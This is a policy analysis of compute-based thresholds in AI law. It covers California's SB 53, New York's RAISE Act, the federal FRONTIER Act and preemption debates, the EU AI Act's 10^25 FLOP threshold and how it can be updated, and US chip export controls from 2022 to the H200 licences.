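SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in the duties it imposes. It requires companies to publish and report, which is little burden for a company that crosses the threshold without posing much danger. SB 1047 would have exposed the same company to lawsuits over its precautions. A crude threshold is easier to defend when the duties are light, although neither bill covers a dangerous model that falls below it.

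### What California and New York require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Any developer that has trained or begun to train a model above the threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model it releases. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

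New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its original test combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in computing costs, much as SB 1047 had. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amended Act uses 10^26 and the $500 million revenue test, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a second violation can cost them $3 million, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies and report every year. California has no comparable specialist office.

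Illinois legislators passed SB 315, another frontier safety bill, in 2026, shortly before the first federal draft appeared (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as "closely related" statutes.

### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend whether to change them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

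The department can only recommend changes to the threshold, and only the legislature can make them. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have let an agency change the threshold by regulation, so the law he signed has a weaker update rule.

If legislators accepted a recommendation in January 2027 and passed a bill that year, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, when the 10^26 figure would be more than four years old. If *a* is 3, a capability that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would by then need about 10^24. Legislators can act faster with an urgency bill, but it needs a two-thirds majority.

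The review could still be useful, because a yearly public recommendation would make the threshold harder for legislators to neglect. Other states could also adopt the department's reasoning, as they adopted the definition. But the statute does not specify whether the threshold should follow capability or the frontier.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They put the frontier safety provisions in H.R. 9925 and introduced it on 23 July. Even within one legislature, a comprehensive text had to be divided into several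 bills before committees could deal with it, though Obernolte suggested that the pieces could be joined again for a vote.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers into tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer, which has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, must also publish a risk framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A very large one, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must hire an independent verification organisation. The government licenses these organisations to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough.

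The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and license the verifiers. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development or use for 45 days and, after a fuller finding, impose a renewable 90-day suspension. The California and New York laws don't give any official a comparable power.

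An emergency order would ordinarily extend to any later model trained substantially on the outputs of the suspended one. This partly addresses distillation, but only after the government has identified a dangerous model. A distilled model below the compute threshold would otherwise escape the bill's routine duties.

A more basic fault in the update rule is that the Under Secretary can raise the compute threshold but cannot lower it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best covers models posing catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms. Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower the threshold, so the Under Secretary would have to consider evidence without having the power to act on it.

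An upward-only rule makes sense if the purpose is to keep the law focused on a few companies at the frontier, but the timetable is slow even for that. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least once every two years, take public comments on any increase and wait 180 days after the final rule before it applies. If the Under Secretary acted only at the two-year review, the threshold would stay unchanged for at least two and a half years, while the largest runs would grow about 56-fold at a *g* of 5.

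Other parts of the bill adapt more easily. Every year, the Under Secretary must review the minimum requirements for risk frameworks. An organisation applying for a verification licence must explain how its methods will keep pace with new models, and it can lose the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. But these provisions help only with companies that the threshold already brings under the law.

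### How far the copies agree

The main instruments look alike if one reads only the first row of this table.

| | Order 14110 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, amended | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Over 10^26, with lower test for biological models | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Company test for heavier duties | None | Over $500m revenue a year | Over $500m revenue a year | Over three years: $50m revenue and $1bn AI spending; higher tier at $5bn and $10bn |
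| When duties begin | Within 90 days | January 2026 | January 2027 | Up to a year after enactment for frameworks |
| How the number changes | Commerce Secretary, up or down | New statute, after yearly advice | New statute | Under Secretary, upwards only |

The federal bill shares more than the 10^26 number with California's law. It copies the law's definition of a foundation model, and both texts define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Both also count the compute used for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. Biden's order didn't say whether to count those stages, so the same model could fall below 10^26 on a narrow reading of the order and above it under California's law.

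The company tests in the federal bill and the state laws divide developers differently. A start-up that earned $100 million a year and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be a large developer under the federal bill but not in California or New York. A company that earned $600 million a year and spent $300 million on AI over three years would be a large developer in both states but not under the bill. Both companies could afford to rent the chips for a 10^26 run.

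As the 10^26 threshold moved from the executive order into state law, its purpose also changed from giving warning of future models to defining a class of existing ones. To keep its place relative to the largest training runs, the threshold would have had to rise more than a hundredfold by the time New York's law takes effect, assuming a *g* of 5. Using it to define existing models may be sensible, but that use needs a different justification from the one that applied in 2023.

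California, New York and the federal bill also left out the order's trigger for computing clusters, the only part of the order that measured hardware. It could have let Commerce check a developer's reported training total against the machines that developer had available. The bill's audits don't provide this check, because they apply only to companies that already count as large frontier developers, so a company that says it trained below 10^26 would face no audit.

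The copying has given the two state laws a common entry test and a fair amount of common vocabulary, so a developer can count compute the same way for both. But it cannot assume that its duties will be the same in each state, or that the definitions will still match after one legislature amends its own.

### Replacing state laws or setting a minimum

Congress can override state law by statute, which is called preemption. Several attempts to do this for AI preceded the FRONTIER Act. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and limit their access to some broadband funds, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI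 framework specifics* (2026).

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can make one harder for a state to keep. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over it, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) thought the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements.

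The June draft would have frozen state laws on building AI models for three years. The July bill is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

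The bill gives large developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks but does not similarly delay the ban on state rules. For some months, a state might be unable to enforce its own requirement before the federal one begins. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, wanted state laws to remain until their replacements were ready, in comments carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's law protects whistleblowers, so replacing it could remove that protection along with duplicate rules.

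The industry argues for one rulebook on the basis of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, and it counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster firms would adopt AI. The count covers AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence of the cost of complying with the few frontier statutes, whose definitions already overlap.

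Matt Schruers, who leads the association, made a better argument at a conference in December 2026. He said that states could define the same product differently and that smaller businesses would find the differences hardest to afford. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress hadn't. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed freeze (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His point applies more strongly to the July bill, which would bar state action indefinitely and give the Under Secretary no power to lower the threshold.

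On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set a minimum level of protection. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. If a compute threshold counts as part of that protection, a state could lower its own to cover models that the federal law misses. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

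It may be hard to tell whether a state law or the federal law is more protective. A state law might cover more companies than the federal law but give them longer to report an incident. Someone would then have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. Comparing them clause by clause would leave companies following a mixture of state and federal duties, which the industry wants to avoid.

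SB 53 already contains a more modest way to connect state and federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule as an adequate substitute for the state's reporting requirement, and developers that follow the federal rule then meet the state requirement too. This would spare companies duplicate reports and let California keep its own law, but it would depend on there being a suitable federal rule.

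Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full revised text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so she would have to introduce a new one. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump has spent the past year trying to remove the state laws that her revision would protect.

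## The European Union's 10^25 threshold and the power to change it

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new statute. Neither California nor New York gave any agency that power. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, and that threshold was still in force in late November 2026. Slow legislation therefore doesn't explain why it hasn't changed.

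### Which models carry the heavier duties

Under the AI Act, companies that put a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) on the EU market have basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

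The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, gives two ways for a model to enter this heavier class. First, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Second, the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

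Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives the number of parameters, the size of the data set, training compute and the types of input and output as examples. The annex also includes benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Commission presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider could therefore face the heavier duties for a small model that many businesses use, which couldn't happen under the US frontier laws.

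The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. Companies allocate chips before a training run begins, so this duty can arise before training starts. A provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk, the provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons.

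The definition of high-impact capabilities gives the EU threshold a purpose, whereas California's law doesn't specify one for its threshold. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says it expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change as the most advanced models improve, and on that reading the threshold should change with it.

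But the Act also defines systemic risk by harm to public health, safety and security, and a dangerous model can still cause such harm after it falls behind the frontier. Its provider could argue that it no longer has high-impact capabilities. The Commission could then designate it as a systemic-risk model because of its reach, though a model used by a few skilled attackers may not have much reach.

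### What the Commission counts

The guidelines also generally require providers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities when measuring training compute, including fine-tuning and the production of private synthetic data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges existing models, it must add the compute used to train each of them.

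Providers can exclude the compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain. In distillation, they can also exclude the compute used to train the teacher model, but they must count the compute the teacher uses to generate private training material. The guidelines therefore leave most of the distillation gap open.

There are two standard ways to estimate the total. A provider can multiply the number of chips (N) by the seconds they ran (L), their peak speed (H) and the share of that speed they achieved (U):

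C = N × L × H × U

One of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half their peak speed, which comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For many language models, the provider can instead use

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. By this formula, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, an error equal to about two months of growth in the largest training runs.

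The EU counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. If a chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, an hour of 8-bit training adds twice as much to the total. TPP adjusts for bit length, so anyone converting between the two measures has to know which number format the developer used.

Training done after a model's release still counts toward the 10^25 threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further development by the original provider is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model, so a company that keeps training a released model can cross the threshold later. The compute that customers use to run the model doesn't count.

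According to the law firm Freshfields, another company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The company's duties cover only the modification.

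That test is lenient for large models. Austria's regulator estimates that training Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it and stay below the one-third line, although a new model trained with that much compute would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. This gap is more serious because Heim and Koessler found that modest post-training can be worth a several-fold increase in training compute.

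The Commission doesn't appear to have revised these guidelines in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to April and July of that year, but those dates are probably mistakes, since the criterion it describes is the one from 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) page gives the publication date as 18 July 2025, and a Swedish version of the page from August 2026 still listed the original documents.

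The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission proposed a lower compute threshold in its April 2025 consultation and raised it by July, after deciding that some of its examples were research models unlike the ones the Act should cover. It could do this in three months because the guidelines aren't binding. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, so changing it takes a formal procedure.

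### How a delegated act would change the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. It would do so by delegated act, a measure that changes limited parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. Article 97, as legislators adopted it in 2024, sets the steps:

1. The Commission drafts the act. It has no deadline for starting and no duty to review the number every year.
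2. It consults experts named by the member states. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
3. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the member states' governments sit.
4. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments. They can reject the act but can't rewrite it.
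5. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both tell the Commission that they have no objection.

Parliament or the Council can also withdraw the Commission's power. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either of them opposes the extension.

Steps 3 to 5 ordinarily take three to six months. If we assume that drafting and consultation take another three, a full change would take six to nine months. Over nine months, the largest training runs would grow about 3.3-fold at a *g* of 5, and the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall by a factor of 2.3 if *a* is 3, or 3.8 if it is 6. A threshold that was right at the start would therefore be off by a factor of two to four when it took effect. The Commission could allow for this by forecasting these changes when it sets the threshold, and an error of that size does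 limited harm to a first filter. But a threshold that closely tracked the frontier would need revising about every five months, which the procedure couldn't deliver.

The Commission's power to amend the threshold is still, on paper, one of the better update rules among the threshold laws. The Commission can move the number up or down, whereas the federal FRONTIER Act would allow only increases. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators, which might catch capable models trained with modest compute. It is less clear whether this power would let the Commission replace the number with a formula that adjusts itself.

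### Three years at the same number

By the summer of 2025, the Commission was considering changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the Commission would brief governments on its plans on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut it. The Act already gave providers a right to contest, and the Commission had spelled out the procedure less than two weeks earlier, so it isn't clear what a new mechanism would have added.

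The Commission also had technical advice from a pool of outside experts, which its research arm, the Joint Research Centre, ran from September 2024 to June 2025 (JRC, 2025). In October 2025 the centre published six reports from that work, one of them on training compute thresholds. The others covered topics including safety benchmarks, a model's reach and ways to identify high-impact capabilities, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The Commission would need these measures if it wanted to rely less on compute.

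LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early 2026 made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year. The same note lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria, though it was unclear whether that ruled out action during the year. By April, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, though experts and governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) added that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

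Meanwhile the EU amended the AI Act by ordinary legislation. The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). The final regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends Article 50 and then Article 56, with nothing in between, so the rules on systemic risk in Articles 51 to 55 didn't change.

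The regulation affects general-purpose models in smaller ways. The Commission's AI Office gains sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and the EU must give the office adequate resources. The Commission must also assess whether the voluntary codes of practice cover the duties of model providers.

A full legislative procedure took about eight months, but sixteen months after the reported plan for an update, the Commission had not adopted a delegated act, which is supposed to be the quicker route. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of its simplification package, so the omission from the Omnibus was probably deliberate. The delegated act was delayed because the Commission hadn't chosen to act. The procedure in Article 97 can't account for the delay, because the three-month period for objections starts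 only once the Commission has adopted an act.

It has since gained the power to enforce the threshold. From 2 August 2026 it could evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Later that month it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. In October it was still reviewing the answers, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, defended the Act's ability to keep up by pointing to its coverage of a model's whole life cycle and to the scientific panel.

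The Commission's online text of Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 on 23 November 2026. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. By that date the Commission appears to have published no list and announced no designation, although it has been able to designate models since August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions neither a designated model nor a new threshold. Companies may well have notified their models in private, but without a list outsiders can't see which models the Commission treats as having systemic risk or whether any provider has successfully contested the classification.

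### How many models will pass the threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. It assumes that the total compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one given three times the weight. The paper allocates 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

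Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In data from 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used a fairly stable share of the compute, about 90 per cent. The size of the largest model was harder to predict, so they let its share of the year's training compute vary between roughly 5 and 50 per cent. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

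| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10^26 by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The bottom row shows a relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run. The number of models it covers hardly changes, so a regulator could plan its staffing around it. But comparing that number with 165 exaggerates the difference, because the upper rows count every model released so far and the bottom row counts only one year's releases. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, compared with 15 under the relative threshold, which would cut the regulator's new work by about two-thirds.

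The real counts for 2020 to 2023 fell inside all the intervals from Kumar and Manning's model, but they had fitted it to data that included those years, which weakens the test. Their 2024 forecast is a little more persuasive because the only data they used from that year was the size of the largest AI model. They estimated 23 AI models above 10^25, and a separate count found 24.

The forecast isn't a count of models under the AI Act, because some of these models will never reach the European market, and those released there before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The forecast could also be too low, because its database omits less prominent models and companies that modify existing models may add to the total. If developers move more compute from training to inference than the forecast assumes, fewer models will exceed either threshold.

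### Raising, lowering or leaving the number

By December 2026, three years after the political agreement, the drift formula gives very different corrections depending on what the threshold is meant to track. If *g* is 5, the threshold would have to rise 125-fold, to about 1.25 × 10^27, to keep its place relative to the largest runs. To keep covering the capabilities of a 10^25 model from 2023, it would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 if *a* is 3, or to 4.6 × 10^22 if *a* is 6. The last figure is below the line at which the Commission considers a model general-purpose.

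Neither extreme would make a sensible law. Kumar and Manning expected only two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026, so a threshold there might cover almost none. The lower figures would classify nearly every general-purpose model as a systemic risk, which would leave the category with little purpose. Realistic proposals are more modest, such as Erben and colleagues' recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26.

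That increase would cut the median forecast for the end of 2026 from 77 models to 24. Companies some way behind the frontier would avoid duties meant for the leaders, as France and Germany wanted, and the AI Office could spend more time on each remaining model. The increase also fits the Act's definition, since a model that barely passes 10^25 is unlikely to match the most advanced ones. Companies could use their right to contest to remove such models one at a time, but each case takes work from both sides and the duties apply in the meantime.

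The main reason to keep or lower the threshold is that a given capability takes less compute to reach over time. If *a* is 3, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 is about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP using the methods of late 2023. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25. Raising the threshold to 10^26 could therefore exempt models more capable than any the negotiators had seen from the heavier duties. The forecast of the number of models does not show whether those capabilities have proved harmless.

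The Commission could raise the threshold with less risk if it had a working method for designating dangerous models below it. It has the legal power to designate them and six technical reports to draw on. But its early 2026 priorities put the threshold review ahead of the systemic-risk criteria. If the Commission followed that order, raising the threshold would remove models from the systemic-risk class before it had shown that it could designate the dangerous ones.

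Another response to the growing numbers, suggested by Kumar and Manning, is to give the regulator more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models. This would avoid choosing a new threshold, but it would cost more and might require changes to other parts of the Act.

Companies also want to know which rules will apply before they commit chips to a long training run. A fixed threshold makes the rules more predictable, and frequent changes would make them less so. Kumar and Manning describe a relative threshold that would reduce developers' uncertainty about their rivals' training runs. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator would set the largest existing model as the reference for the whole period. Developers would then know the threshold for the next three months, but perhaps not for a longer run.

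Companies have known since mid-2025 that the Commission might change the 10^25 threshold, but they still don't know when or by how much, so leaving it alone gives them less certainty than it appears to. The Commission could reduce that uncertainty by committing to decide on a fixed date each year whether to change the threshold, and by applying any new number only to training runs that start after it takes effect. Article 51(3) neither requires nor prohibits such a timetable.

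## US chip export controls from 2022 to the H200 licences

The US government limited which AI chips could go to China and then changed its position five times, over much the same three years in which the European Commission left one number unchanged. Most of the US changes came through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can put a rule into effect at once. These controls are therefore a test of whether fast rule-making is enough to keep a compute limit current.

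### Two limits and the chips that fitted under them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first limit on 7 October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on the measure BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP).

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. Exporting it therefore required a licence, and BIS's policy was to refuse most applications by default.

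BIS had a good reason to consider the links between chips. Developers divide a large training run among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave processors idle. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing the links and keeping the full processing speed. Nvidia did this with the A800 and the H800, its Chinese-market versions of the A100 and the newer H100. Engineers can partly make up for slow links by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

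BIS had asked for comments on whether the control should be broader, and it published a replacement in October 2023. The new rule dropped the condition about links and kept the TPP threshold of 4,800. That was enough to cover the A800, which has the same TPP as the A100, and the H800, which has a TPP of about 16,000. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials credited the new performance density measure, but that measure is mainly used to control smaller chips.

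Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its advanced processing silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have sold small chips, each just below the TPP limit, and customers could have bought more of them. The strictest controls applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their density was 5.92 or more. Lighter controls applied from a TPP of 2,400 for most chips, and from 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2.

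Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 below the lighter tier. Nvidia kept the density down to about 2.9 by using a full-sized piece of silicon, about 814 square millimetres, with much of its processing capacity disabled. The H100 is up to 6.69 times as fast as the H20 in the number formats used for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

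The H20 sold very well in China despite its slow processor. Chinese companies liked Nvidia's software, and the chip kept its fast memory, which the 2023 limits didn't cover. Memory speed matters greatly for inference because a chip running a language model has to keep reading the model's weights from memory. A chip with a slow processor and fast memory could therefore serve customers well even if it was a poor choice for training.

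Both limits had to be precise so that exporters could tell whether they needed a licence, but this also let Nvidia design chips to fit them. Nvidia could sell a chip just below the line freely, whereas BIS would probably refuse a licence for one just above it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, so the company had good reason to stay below the line. It could preserve any feature that BIS left out of the formula. Adding more measures to the formula narrows the choice of designs, but it also makes the rule harder to follow, and some useful design may still fit.

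### The H20 and the trade negotiations

The 2023 limits lasted about 18 months before the government went beyond them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, and any other chip that matched its memory or link speeds, needed a licence. This dealt with the gap in the formula, but the government did it by instructing a company rather than publishing a new general limit. In practice, the licence requirement stopped sales.

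In July the administration again allowed exports of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 to China. The H20 had not changed since April, and Chinese manufacturers had hardly had time to catch up with it. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, protested that the H20 still significantly outperformed anything Huawei could make, especially in memory.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* places the approvals in the context of President Trump's negotiations with China over the terms of export controls. Some former officials objected that the United States had previously refused to bargain over such controls. Refusing had a practical reason, because once a control can be exchanged for concessions, China has more reason to press for its removal, and companies have to guess at the state of the talks as well as read the rule.

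Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025 and said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). On 8 December, after Huang had lobbied for months for more access to the Chinese market, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers.

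According to press reports recounted in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, the decision also rested partly on performance gains by Huawei. Moolenaar replied that those gains came from a chip Huawei had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next product would probably be worse because it would depend on Chinese factories. If he was right, Huawei's progress was a reason to enforce the controls better rather than relax them.

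### A limit drawn around existing chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule in 38 days. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January without a prior comment period. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its main memory.

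The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200's TPP is about 16,000. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 20,900, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes per second. The rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth are both just above the MI325X's figures. BIS set these 2026 limits to fit existing chips, a reversal from 2022 and 2023, when Nvidia adapted its chips to the limits then in force.

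The rule is harder to exploit with a specially designed chip because it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and exporters must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. It also counts memory, which the 2023 formula had missed. So BIS had learned from the A800 and the H20, even though the new rule let far more powerful chips through.

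Exporters have to meet several other conditions:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.

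The volume condition is the closest these controls come to an automatic update rule, because the number of chips China may receive rises with American purchases. China can receive up to a third of the two countries' combined total. But the condition counts units of each product separately, so it does not cap the total computing power China can buy. American customers had also been buying the H200 for some time, so Nvidia had a large allowance from the start.

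The laboratory test improves on the 2022 rule, which relied on the highest speed the manufacturer advertised. It confirms what a chip can do before it leaves the country, but not where the chip is a year later.

The rule also treats a Chinese company differently depending on where it puts its chips. BIS reviews an application case by case if the data centre is in China, but still presumes that it will refuse the same company's application for a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The security reason for this is hard to see, since American officials could probably inspect the Malaysian site more easily.

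### The government's share of the sales

As an unusual condition of the 2025 H20 approvals, Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the sales. For the H200, the share rose to 25 per cent. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* describes the 25 per cent as a tariff on chips imported into the United States before they go on to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips would not normally pass through the United States, but they must be tested in an American laboratory.

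The form of the payment matters because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A tariff collected when the chips enter the United States may avoid that ban, at least formally. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to examine whether the government has authority to take a share of licensed sales at all.

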